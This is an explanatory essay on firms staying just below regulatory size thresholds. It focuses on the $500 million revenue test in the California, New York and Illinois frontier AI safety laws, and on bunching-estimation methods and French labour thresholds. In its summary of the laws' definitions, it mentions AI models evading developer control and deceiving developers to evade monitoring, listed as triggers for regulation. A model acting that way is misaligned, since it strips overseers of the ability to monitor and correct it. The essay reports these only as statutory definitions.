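# Firms That Stay Just Below Regulatory Size Thresholds, and Whether AI Developers Would Do the Same

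## Size thresholds in law and the duties that start at $500 million for AI developers

Many laws put extra duties on a firm once its number of employees, assets or revenue reaches a certain level, called a size threshold. France adds a set of labour obligations at 50 employees, American banking rules tighten at $10 billion in assets, and three US states now require more of an artificial intelligence developer once its annual revenue passes $500 million. Firms may stay just below a threshold to avoid the duties that come with it.

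In several countries, some firms stay just below regulatory size thresholds. Economists call the pattern bunching, meaning an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold, usually with a gap just above it. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as headcount rises, so an excess of firms at 49 employees and a shortage at 51 suggest that the threshold has changed what firms do or what they report. The pattern alone doesn't show which, because a company listed at 49 may have turned down a hire, or it may employ 53 people and have reported its headcount incorrectly.

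Lawmakers usually exempt small firms because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Compliance cost is whatever a firm spends or gives up to meet a duty, including staff time, fees, disclosure and legal exposure. A firm of any size needs someone to read the law, write the required document and run the reporting system. If that work cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, it would take 10% of revenue from a firm with $20 million in sales and 0.1% from a firm with $2 billion. If large firms also cause most of the harm, an exemption spares small firms a heavy burden and gives up little protection.

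The assumption that smaller firms do less harm is weaker for AI than for factory accidents, because what a model can do does not depend on its maker's sales. California's lawmakers acknowledged this in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. They wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but warned that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

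An exemption also gives firms a reason to stay small, and how easily they can do so depends partly on how the law measures size. Most size laws count a firm together with its affiliates, which are companies that control it, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. Without such a rule, a business with $600 million in revenue could split into two with $300 million each. The law must also set a look-back period, the past period over which it measures a firm's size to decide which duties apply now. If that period is short, a firm can change its status with one unusual year.

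### The two-part test

SB 53 was the first of the three state laws. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which legislators then rewrote through an Assembly bill, the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*. The Illinois General Assembly enacted SB 315 as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws use a two-part test, worded nearly identically, for who owes the heavier duties, and a company must meet both parts.

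A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A company that has never started training a model of that size has no duties under these laws, regardless of its revenue.

A frontier developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

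That revenue is company-wide. None of the three definitions is limited to income from AI or to sales within the state, and none of the laws defines "gross revenues" any further. A carmaker with $20 billion in sales would therefore become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training its first model above the computing threshold, even though the model had not yet earned anything. A laboratory with far better models but almost no revenue would stay in the group with lighter duties. The revenue threshold separates frontier developers by their financial resources, and SB 53 makes this fairly explicit by directing the state's Department of Technology to review each year whether the definition still fits "well-resourced frontier developers".

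The revenue test looks only at the previous calendar year, with no averaging across years. A frontier developer with $501 million in revenue in 2027 becomes large on January 1, 2028. If its revenue falls to $499 million in 2028, it returns to the group with lighter duties in 2029. The computing test in California and New York can't be reversed this way, because it covers a person who "has trained" a model of the required size at any time.

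### What changes at $500 million

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the three laws define in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A critical safety incident is, roughly, such a harm occurring, a loss of control or theft of a model that leads to death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

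| Matter | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Report with each new model | Basic facts: website, contact channel, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | A published framework that the developer must follow and review yearly (Illinois: from 2028) |
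| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois); within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No extra reporting duty |
| Models in internal use | No duty | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, every three months or on another schedule |
| Public statements | No materially false statement about catastrophic risk | No materially false statement about following the framework |
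| Registration | No duty | New York: every two years. Illinois: every year. Both charge for the regulator's costs |
| Independent audit | No duty | Illinois: every year from 2028 |
| Civil penalties | None in these laws | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

A firm that stays below the threshold avoids the duties in the right-hand column. Of these, the framework probably requires the most writing. It has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it handles models that evade its oversight. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly adds legal exposure, because a developer that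 breaks its own framework now breaks the law. A newcomer nearing $500 million without a framework would also have to create one from scratch.

Registration may be more than a formality for a start-up. Under A. 9449, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. A privately held company must list in it everyone who has owned 5% or more of the company at any time in the past five years. Large developers also pay for the office that supervises them, in "pro rata shares", but the bill doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If few developers register, each share could be large.

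The Illinois audit is the most intrusive requirement. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, and reports on the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the auditor's report and a redacted copy of it.

The same size threshold determines who faces penalties. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue. New York's is limited in the same way, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes the act as reserving its most onerous requirements, and the related civil enforcement, for large frontier developers. New York also has a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who runs a "large frontier model" without registering, but only large developers have to register. The bill never defines "large frontier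 model". An earlier, engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also limits its civil penalty to large developers, and adds failure to have an audit to the list of violations.

So crossing $500 million adds new duties and also exposes a developer to fines for breaking the duties it already had. If a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue loses control of a model and the model injures someone, the developer must tell California within 15 days, but SB 53 provides no fine if it fails to do so.

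A developer below the $500 million threshold still faces some legal exposure. SB 53 forbids all frontier developers, regardless of revenue, from silencing or punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Those employees can sue, a judge can order the company to stop, and a successful plaintiff can recover attorney's fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. A. 9449 has no whistleblower section and creates no private right to sue. The engrossed Illinois text contains similar protections for employees of every frontier developer, but it also creates no private right to sue.

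### How the line came to be at $500 million

At the start of July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test. It applied to any "large developer", defined by computing power alone. In its analysis for a July 16 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 53*, 2025) proposed also requiring annual revenue of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", which is the fixed-cost argument for exempting small firms. The same proposed amendments would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030.

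Eight weeks later, legislators had raised the figure to $500 million. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while the AI developer Anthropic supported it. The $500 million threshold seems to have come at least as much from bargaining as from any estimate of how large a company must be to bear the cost of complying.

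One of the September changes narrowed the gap between the duties above and below the threshold. The July draft applied only to large developers, so under the committee's amendment a company with $101 million in revenue would have had every duty, while one with $99 million would have had none. The final version added lighter duties for frontier developers below the threshold. A frontier developer with revenue just under $500 million has to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, so by staying there it avoids only the additional duties of large developers.

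Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to redefine a large developer by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by January 1, 2027, which will take effect only if the Legislature passes them. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training a model which duties will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Revenue is hard for outsiders to verify when the developer is a private company that publishes no accounts.

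According to a summary on the site Granted AI, New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as aligning the act with California's law. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the changes replaced the computing-cost test with the $500 million revenue requirement, lowered the penalties,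 and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The switch from total training spending to annual revenue changed which developers count as large. A laboratory that had spent $300 million on training and earned $50 million in a year would have met the old test but falls well short of the new one. Total past spending can only rise, so a developer that had crossed the old threshold could never have gone back under it. Revenue is counted separately for each calendar year, so a company near the new threshold can try to stay below it from year to year.

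Illinois copied the two-part test, including California's $500 million threshold. It was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California had removed its own audit requirement in the same round of amendments that set the threshold. Because Illinois added back one of the duties California had removed, developers now have more to avoid by staying below $500 million than they did when legislators first chose that figure.

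### Dates and registration

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Hochul signed the final RAISE Act amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the substantive obligations, including the framework and the audit, begin only in 2028. A developer that first becomes large after that has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The Illinois registration requirement starts earlier, and large developers need a disclosure statement on file from January 1, 2027.

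New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, with the same January 1 deadline. The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) is in charge. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Neither the law nor the state's announcement names a company that must register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), however, includes OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

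New York's office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. The list will show which companies have declared themselves above the threshold, but not which ones are just below it. Revenue in 2026 determines who must register this January. To avoid having to register in 2028, a frontier developer would have to keep its 2027 revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, at or below $500 million.

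## When staying below a threshold pays, and how a pile-up is measured

A frontier developer that expects $504 million in revenue next year can take on the duties of a large developer, or turn away $4 million in business and avoid them. Turning the business away pays if the profit on those sales would be less than the cost of the duties. A French firm about to hire its fiftieth employee and an American bank nearing $10 billion in assets face the same choice.

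### The firm's choice

Let T be the size threshold, C the yearly cost of the duties above it, and m the profit a firm makes on each additional dollar of revenue. Suppose the firm's natural size, meaning its revenue without the law, is T + x. If it grows to that size instead of stopping at T, it earns an extra m × x but pays C. Stopping is more profitable when m × x is less than C, which is true for firms with natural sizes between T and T + C/m.

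With a margin of 20% and duties that cost $2 million a year, C/m is $10 million. A firm with a natural size of $504 million would give up $800,000 in profit to save $2 million, so it stays below the $500 million threshold. A firm with a natural size of $530 million would give up $6 million for the same saving, so it crosses. Only firms that would otherwise have between $500 million and $510 million in revenue gain by staying below the threshold.

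The cost can also be set as a share of profit. A firm with $500 million in revenue and a 20% margin makes $100 million in profit. If the duties cost 1% of profit, C is $1 million and the range is $5 million, or 1% of the threshold. The margin cancels out here only because an extra dollar of revenue earns as much as the average dollar. A firm that has already paid for its staff and equipment may earn much more on extra sales. If it makes 5% overall and 40% on additional revenue, 1% of its profit is $250,000 and the range shrinks to $625,000.

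How a firm stays below the threshold also matters. Turning customers away costs it the full margin on those sales, while moving an invoice from December to January only delays the revenue by a few weeks. If shifting revenue cost one cent per dollar, a firm could justify shifting up to $200 million to avoid duties costing $2 million, provided it had that much to shift. Cheap methods make the affected range much wider, so later estimates depend heavily on whether firms change their real size or only their reported size.

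Firms in Japan are exempt from the national value-added tax if their sales are at or below a threshold. Hotei and Miyakawa found that firms of middling productivity were the most likely to hold their sales at the threshold, and that they did so more often when compliance cost more. The C/m condition predicts this, since the least productive firms never get near the threshold and the most productive would lose too much by stopping there.

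### Notches and kinks

Economists call the thresholds described so far notches. Total cost jumps at a notch, so growing by one unit can lower a firm's profit. At a kink, each unit above the line costs more than those below it, but total cost doesn't jump. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) describes a notch as a sudden change in the level of a choice set, meaning the options people can choose from, and a kink as a sudden change in its slope.

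Kinks and notches can both produce a pile-up, but only a notch leaves a gap above the line. Suppose the margin on additional revenue shrinks by one percentage point for every $2 million a firm adds, and reaches zero at the firm's natural size. A government then creates a kink by charging 5% on revenue above $500 million. Firms that would have had more than $510 million now stop $10 million short of their natural size, because the next dollar would earn less than the 5% charge. A firm that would have had $512 million, for example, ends up with $502 million. Firms with natural sizes between $500 million and $510 million all stop at exactly $500 million and form a pile. There is no gap above the pile because larger firms have moved down into the space those in the pile left.

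If the 5% charge is replaced with a fixed cost of $2 million for any firm above the line, a firm that crosses earns as much on its next dollar of sales as it did before, so it grows to its natural size. Firms with natural sizes up to about $528 million stay at $500 million instead, because the extra profit from crossing would be less than the $2 million cost. No firm ends up between the two figures. The range is wider than the earlier $10 million because the last sales before a firm's natural size bring in very little profit. The largest of these firms gives up revenue that would have earned about 7% on average, and $2 million divided by 7% is roughly $28 million. The relevant m is the margin on the sales a firm gives up, which may be well below the margin in its accounts.

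A proportional cost can also create a notch if it applies to all of a firm's revenue or employees once the firm crosses the threshold. A 1% levy on all revenue, charged only to firms above $500 million, costs a firm $5 million as soon as it crosses. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen model French firms as facing both a fixed charge and a higher cost for every employee. Both deter firms from crossing, and the higher cost per employee also makes firms above the threshold smaller.

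The $500 million threshold in the AI laws is mostly a notch. A developer with $501 million in revenue needs the same framework, registration and (in Illinois) audit as one with $50 billion.

Pakistan's income tax offered an unusually clear test of the difference. Its rates rose in steps, and each higher rate applied to a person's entire income rather than only to the part above the line. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied about a million tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008. For self-employed people, the tax rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so crossing that line cost 7,500 rupees. Dividing that amount by the share of each extra rupee that a taxpayer keeps gives the width of a range above the line where nobody should want to be, because a person there could take home more by earning less. This is the C/m calculation with the added tax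 in place of compliance cost. Kleven and Waseem treat this range as the minimum response, since people who dislike extra work will also reduce their earnings to the line from above that range.

In 2008, the government let wage earners choose between the old schedule and a new one with kinks, which in effect removed the notches. The pile-ups and gaps at the old notches disappeared. Kleven and Waseem sometimes saw a small pile-up at the new kinks, but none was statistically significant.

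### Waiting a year

A growing firm must decide each year whether to stay below the threshold, and the profit it gives up by staying depends on how fast it would otherwise grow. Take a firm at the threshold with $500 million in revenue that would otherwise add $2 million a year, again with a 20% margin and duties that cost $2 million a year. Staying there costs it $400,000 in lost profit in the first year, $800,000 in the second and $1.6 million in the fourth. Over four years, it gives up $4 million to save $8 million. In the fifth year, its revenue would otherwise have reached $510 million, so the lost profit equals the $2 million it saves and it no longer gains by staying.

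By contrast, a firm whose revenue is about to double from $400 million would have to turn away $300 million in sales to stay at the line. It would lose $60 million in profit to save the same $2 million, and it may lose more if the customers it turns away sign long contracts with a competitor.

Some costs also arise only once, such as the cost of writing a first safety framework. Waiting postpones these costs without removing them. For a firm that borrows at 10%, delaying a $5 million set-up cost by a year saves about $500,000 in interest.

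A pile-up should therefore consist mainly of slow-growing firms, because a firm that grows from $300 million to $600 million in a year never appears near the threshold in yearly figures.

### Counting the excess and the missing firms

To measure a pile-up, researchers must estimate how many firms would have been near the threshold without the law. Emmanuel Saez published the first widely used method in 2010, for taxpayers at kinks in the US income tax. He drew a straight line between the numbers of taxpayers on either side of the pile-up. Raj Chetty and co-authors replaced the straight line with a flexible curve in 2011, and Kleven and Waseem later adapted the approach to notches. Suzuki's *Bunching Estimation and Its Theoretical and Empirical Progress* sets out the common procedure.

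The researcher first sorts firms into narrow bins by size and counts the firms in each bin. The next step is to mark off a region around the threshold where the law seems to have changed the counts. Using only the bins outside that region, the researcher fits a polynomial, a curve of the form

count = b₀ + b₁s + b₂s² + … + bₚsᵖ,

where s is the size of firms in the bin. Extending the curve across the marked-off region gives the counterfactual distribution, the estimated spread of sizes if the threshold did not exist. The excess mass is the number of firms just below the line beyond what the curve predicts, and the missing mass is the shortfall above it.

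The table below uses invented figures for 1,020 firms with revenue between $450 million and $550 million. The fitted curve is a straight line, and the marked-off region runs from $480 million to $520 million.

| Revenue ($ million) | Firms observed | Fitted curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450–460 | 121 | 120 | +1 |
| 460–470 | 114 | 116 | −2 |
| 470–480 | 113 | 112 | +1 |
| 480–490 | 118 | 108 | +10 |
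| 490–500 | 144 | 104 | +40 |
| 500–510 | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| 510–520 | 86 | 96 | −10 |
| 520–530 | 91 | 92 | −1 |
| 530–540 | 90 | 88 | +2 |
| 540–550 | 83 | 84 | −1 |

The excess mass is 10 + 40 = 50 firms, and the missing mass is also 50. At a notch the two should match, because the firms in the pile came from the gap. So researchers usually set the lower edge of the marked-off region by eye, then raise the upper edge until the missing mass equals the excess. At a kink there is no gap to balance, and firms further up have also become smaller. Chetty and co-authors therefore raised the counts above the line and refitted the curve until it accounted for everyone in the pile.

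Researchers can also use the excess to estimate how far firms moved and, from that, a compliance cost that no firm has disclosed. Near the threshold, the fitted curve has about 10.2 firms per $1 million of revenue, so 50 extra firms correspond to a revenue range of about $4.9 million. If that range equals C/m and the margin is 20%, the duties cost these firms about $1 million a year.

That figure assumes every firm can adjust its size freely, and many can't. In the table, 60 firms remain between $500 million and $510 million. Some may have low compliance costs or high margins. Others may have signed contracts they can't cancel or may not know about the rule. Kleven and Waseem measured this inertia by counting the people who stayed in the range where earning less would have left them better off. Between 50% and 80% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners in that range didn't move.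 They concluded that if everyone had been free to respond, the pile-ups would have been two to five times larger for the self-employed and ten times larger for wage earners. If half the firms in the invented table were unable to adjust, the range for the others would be about $10 million and the implied cost about $2 million.

Inertia also makes the effect of a new threshold hard to judge early. Suzuki notes that pile-ups tend to be larger where tax schedules have been stable for longer, and that they can persist for a time after a kink is removed.

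Researchers usually test whether an excess could be chance by shuffling the small deviations from the fitted curve, re-estimating the excess many times and seeing how much it varies. With enough data, the result can be decisive. In Colombia, government purchases below certain values go through simpler procedures. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) found an excess of 49,631 purchases just below the small-purchase threshold, with a standard error of 2,076. The excess made up 86% of all purchases in the last 5% below the threshold.

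### The curve is an assumption

The most serious objection concerns the fitted curve. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, point out that nobody can observe how many people would have been in the affected range without the threshold, because the threshold has moved them. A pile of 50 firms could form because many firms per $1 million of revenue moved a short distance, or because a few per $1 million moved a long way. Researchers can't tell which happened from the size of the pile alone, and fitting a polynomial gives them the distance only by assuming how densely firms would have been spread above the line.

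Blomquist and colleagues showed how much the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, using US tax returns from the 1960s similar to those Saez had used. They estimated the elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%. When they left out incomes within $2,000 of the kink, Saez's method gave 0.157 and the polynomial method gave 0.247. When they instead assumed only that the hidden part of the distribution stayed between its heights at the two edges of the excluded region, any elasticity from 0 to 0.385 fitted the data. Leaving out incomes within $4,000 of the kink raised the upper limit to 1.516.

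Blomquist and colleagues accept that a genuine pile-up at a kink shows some response, as long as the underlying distribution has no spike of its own there. They object to precise claims about the size of the response, and so to the compliance costs that researchers infer from a pile-up.

Other economists have tried to keep part of the method by using weaker assumptions. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, assume a limit on how steeply the hidden distribution can rise or fall. For married, self-employed Americans, Saez's approach gives an elasticity of 0.77, but their weaker assumption shows only that it is at least 0.48. They also prove that the width of the empty range above a notch can reveal the size of the response. Blomquist and colleagues reply that real data rarely contain an empty range, and the data from Pakistan do not contain one. *Partial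 Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) derives upper and lower limits from an assumption about the curvature of the distribution.

A pile-up may be easier to measure among firms than among taxpayers, because researchers have a fair idea of what the curve should look like. The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a guide to the method, notes that firm sizes are approximately log-normal, meaning that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. It also describes the usual check, which is to vary the marked-off region and the degree of the polynomial and see whether the estimate changes much. This catches estimates that depend heavily on those choices, but a stable estimate can still be wrong if every version of the curve is wrong in the same way.

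### Round numbers, overlapping rules and false reports

Lawmakers often set thresholds at round numbers, which people tend to report anyway. In Pakistan, almost 60% of self-employed taxpayers reported an income in whole thousands of rupees, so some of the pile-up at 300,000 rupees would have been there even if the tax rate hadn't changed at that point. Kleven and Waseem corrected for this by measuring the spikes at similar round numbers where the tax rate didn't change, and by separately analysing the people who hadn't rounded.

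The Colombian study had a related problem, because 12,561 purchases were worth exactly the threshold amount, which the law allows. Without them, the excess fell from 49,631 to 37,070, still far too large to be chance. Dropping these purchases is cautious, since some buyers may have chosen the exact amount to avoid the stricter procedure. The problem could be worse for private AI companies, because outsiders often know their revenue only from rounded figures in the press.

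Several rules can also start at the same size, in which case the excess measures the response to all of them together. A pile-up at $500 million couldn't show whether developers were avoiding New York's registration or Illinois's audit. Changes in the rules over time can help separate the motives. Suzuki and Kawakubo (2021), in *Are SMEs Avoiding Compliance Costs?*, use three decades of changes to the threshold and rate of Japan's value-added tax to distinguish between firms' reasons for staying small. The one-year gap between Illinois's registration and audit requirements would allow a similar comparison if there were enough developers.

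To separate firms that stayed small from firms that only claimed to, a researcher needs a second source that the firm doesn't control. Kleven and Waseem compared the incomes that Pakistani wage earners declared with what their employers reported to the tax authority, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. Data errors, such as recording 49 employees as 51, can also fill in the gap above the threshold and make a sharp notch look like a kink.

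### Too few AI developers to count

Larger responses can be detected with fewer firms, so no single minimum applies to every case. In the invented table, the fitted curve predicts 212 firms in the two bins below the line, and chance alone would typically move that count by about 15, so an excess of 50 stands out clearly. With a tenth as many firms, the excess would be 5 and chance would move the count by 4 or 5, so the excess could easily be chance. For an effect of this size to reach two standard deviations, the usual minimum, there would have to be about 350 firms between $450 million and $550 million. The real requirement is higher, because this calculation ignores uncertainty in the fitted curve.

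Detecting small responses takes far more data. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, adapted the method to look for money launderers who split up payments to stay below a bank's secret alert thresholds. They tested it on simulated data in which they had planted split payments. Among 50,000 transactions, the method detected the splitting when it involved 0.5% of transactions, but not when it involved 0.1%. Among 250,000 transactions, it detected splitting at the 0.1% level in two of three versions of the test.

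Perhaps a dozen companies are frontier developers, and their revenues range from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars. Suppose twelve developers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $10 million and $100 billion, with three in each tenfold range. Even if none were avoiding the law, the chance that at least one had revenue between $450 million and $500 million would be about one in eight. A developer in that range would therefore be only weak evidence of avoidance, and the absence of one wouldn't be evidence against it. Kleven and Waseem's curve was a ninth-degree polynomial, which has ten coefficients to estimate, so a dozen developers would be too few to fit it reliably.

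Combining several years of data wouldn't solve this. Twelve developers over five years make 60 observations, but these aren't independent, because a company's revenue in one year largely determines its revenue in the next. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) found that this dependence makes the standard method detect pile-ups too readily, and that the method overstated the pile-up in data on charities.

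Marx's alternative, following the same organisations over time, is more promising for AI developers. A researcher could compare a developer's growth as it nears $500 million with its own growth before the laws passed. Suzuki notes that a group outside the rule can also supply the counterfactual. A natural choice here is AI companies the laws don't cover because they have never begun training a model above the computing threshold. If frontier developers repeatedly slowed at $480 million while those companies kept growing, that would suggest avoidance. If only one or two developers slowed, an ordinary loss of customers would explain it just as well.

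The timing of a developer's revenue could reveal more than its growth. The threshold applies to revenue in a calendar year, so a developer trying to stay below it might sign unusually few contracts in December and unusually many in January. Quarterly accounts would show this if the developer published them. Press reports usually wouldn't, particularly when they give annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A fast-growing company could have annualised revenue of $600 million in December but have earned only $350 million that year.

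Company filings could show that a developer had changed when it counts sales as revenue, or had moved a product line to a separate company. Comparing the filings with New York's public list of registered large developers might also identify a company that had told investors its revenue was above $500 million in the past year but had not registered.

Internal documents are the most direct evidence of motive. A board paper comparing the cost of an audit with the profit on delayed sales would settle why a developer stayed below the threshold, which a histogram cannot do. But outsiders are unlikely to see such a paper. Turning customers away to stay below $500 million is legal, so regulators would have little reason to demand the documents unless they suspected the developer of misreporting its revenue.

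## Hiring fewer people or reporting fewer: French firms below 50 employees

Garicano and colleagues counted 416 French manufacturers with 49 employees and only 160 with 50. Several economists read that drop as a sign that French employers stop hiring at 49, and one estimate put the cost to the country at 3.4% of GDP. But firms reported these headcounts themselves on their tax returns. Payroll records, which list every employee separately, show little or no clustering of firms at 49.

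### What began at 50 employees

A French firm that reached 50 employees had to organise elections for a works council, a staff body that management must consult on major decisions. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) describes the rules as they stood in 2015. The council's three elected members each had 20 paid hours a month for council work, and the firm had to give the council a room and a budget of 0.2% of payroll. The firm also needed a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, which paid out when the firm's return on equity was above 5%.

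Garicano and colleagues list several more duties. The firm had to report its employment contracts to the government every month, accept a union representative if its workers wanted one, and bear greater liability for workplace accidents. Dismissing ten or more people at once also became much more expensive, because the firm needed a social plan, which is a formal programme to limit job losses and help dismissed workers find other work.

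Working out whether a firm had reached 50 employees was complicated. Part-time staff counted in proportion to their hours, apprentices usually didn't count, and temporary workers counted unless they were replacing someone absent. A firm had to set up a works council once it had reached 50 employees in at least 12 of the previous 36 months, and it then had another year to comply (a 2019 reform made this count more lenient). It had to share profits once it had 50 or more employees for six months of one financial year.

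On tax returns, the excess of firms below the threshold begins at about 46 employees, and the shortage above it lasts until about 58. About 12% of firms with 49 employees reported 49 again the next year, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

### A tax of 2.3% on labour

Garicano and colleagues estimated what these duties cost. They had tax returns for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million firms a year, and based their main estimate on manufacturers in 2000.

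The study uses a model that the economist Robert Lucas published in 1978, in which people differ in managerial ability. The most capable people run firms and everyone else works for them. A manager with ability α and n workers produces αn^θ, where θ is less than 1 because a manager's attention is limited. At θ = 0.8, the study's main value, doubling the staff raises output by 74%. More capable managers gain more from each additional worker, so they run larger firms.

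Once a firm has 50 employees, the rules impose a fixed cost and an extra cost per worker. Some managers therefore stop at 49, while more capable ones go past 50 but hire fewer people than they would without the rules. Employers overall want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages let small firms grow and lead some people to start their own firms.

The estimate depends less on the pile at 49 than on the number of much larger firms. Without the rules, firm sizes should follow a power law, which appears as a straight downward line when both size and the number of firms are on logarithmic scales. If the rules shrink every firm above the threshold by the same proportion, the line continues above 50 with the same slope but at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues could therefore calculate the cost from the size of the drop:

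τ = T^(−(1−θ)/(β−1))

Here τ is the cost of a worker above the threshold relative to one below it, T is the height of the upper line relative to the lower one, and β is the slope, about 1.8. The estimated τ is 1.023, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. This gives a T of about 0.91, or 9% fewer firms at each size than the lower line predicts. The pile of firms at 49 employees and the width of the gap above it determine the estimate of the fixed cost.

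The estimated fixed cost was negative, at minus 94% of one worker's yearly wage. Adding 2.3% of a wage for each of 50 workers gives a total of about a fifth of one worker's wage, so the jump in cost at the threshold is small. A firm with 500 employees bears a cost of more than ten workers' wages. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the record-keeping may have helped firms manage their staff, which would offset part of the cost. The AI laws impose mostly fixed costs, so they have no equivalent to most of what this estimate measures.

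The 2.3% tax estimate depends heavily on θ, which Garicano and colleagues took from earlier research. The tax is 0.7% if θ is 0.9 and 5.9% if θ is 0.5. It also varies by industry, from 0.8% in business services to 3.5% in transport.

Some firms report between 50 and 58 employees, although the model predicts none in that range. To account for them, Garicano and colleagues assumed that recorded headcounts differ randomly from the true ones, typically by about 12%.

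### Who loses, and how much depends on wages

If wages can fall freely, the rules cost France 1.3% of GDP. Almost all of this is what firms spend to comply, including on staff time, union officials and lawyers. The loss from having workers in the wrong firms is only 0.02% of GDP.

French wages can't fall freely, because the minimum wage is high and collective agreements cover about 90% of workers. If wages fall by only 70% of the full adjustment, about 140,000 people lose their jobs and the total loss rises to 3.4% of GDP.

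Garicano and colleagues arrived at 70% by finding the degree of flexibility at which their model reproduced the gap between structural unemployment in France (8.3%) and in the United States (5.7%). Taken literally, this means the rules at 50 employees cause the whole gap, though the two countries' labour markets differ in many other ways. Estimating flexibility from the effect of minimum-wage increases on other wages gave 67%, and using the French finance ministry's economic model gave 62%. At those levels, the loss rises to 3.7% or 4.0% of GDP.

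Small firms gain in every version of the model. With flexible wages, their labour costs fall by 1.8%, they grow by 9%, and their profits rise by about 7%. Large firms pay 0.5% more for labour and shrink by 2.5%. Workers' total pay falls by more than 1%, making them the main losers, although the rules are meant to protect them.

Workers might still be better off if they valued the works council and the other protections highly enough. In that case they should accept lower pay at firms just above the threshold, but Garicano and colleagues found no drop in wages there. They acknowledge that their figures leave out benefits to the rest of society, such as lower public health spending if safety committees prevent accidents.

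Garicano and colleagues had published quite different numbers in a 2013 working paper.

| | 2013 working paper | 2016 article |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data | 2002–2007 | 1995–2007 |
| Extra cost of labour | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Loss if wages fall freely | Under 1% of GDP | 1.3% of GDP |
| Loss if they don't | Over 5% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| Meaning of "don't" | Wages can't fall at all | Wages fall by 70% of the full adjustment |

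The bottom row shows why the larger loss shrank even though the estimated cost of labour went up. With completely rigid wages, all of the adjustment must come through lost jobs. The figure of 1.3% appears in both versions, but it is an addition to labour costs in 2013 and a share of GDP in 2016.

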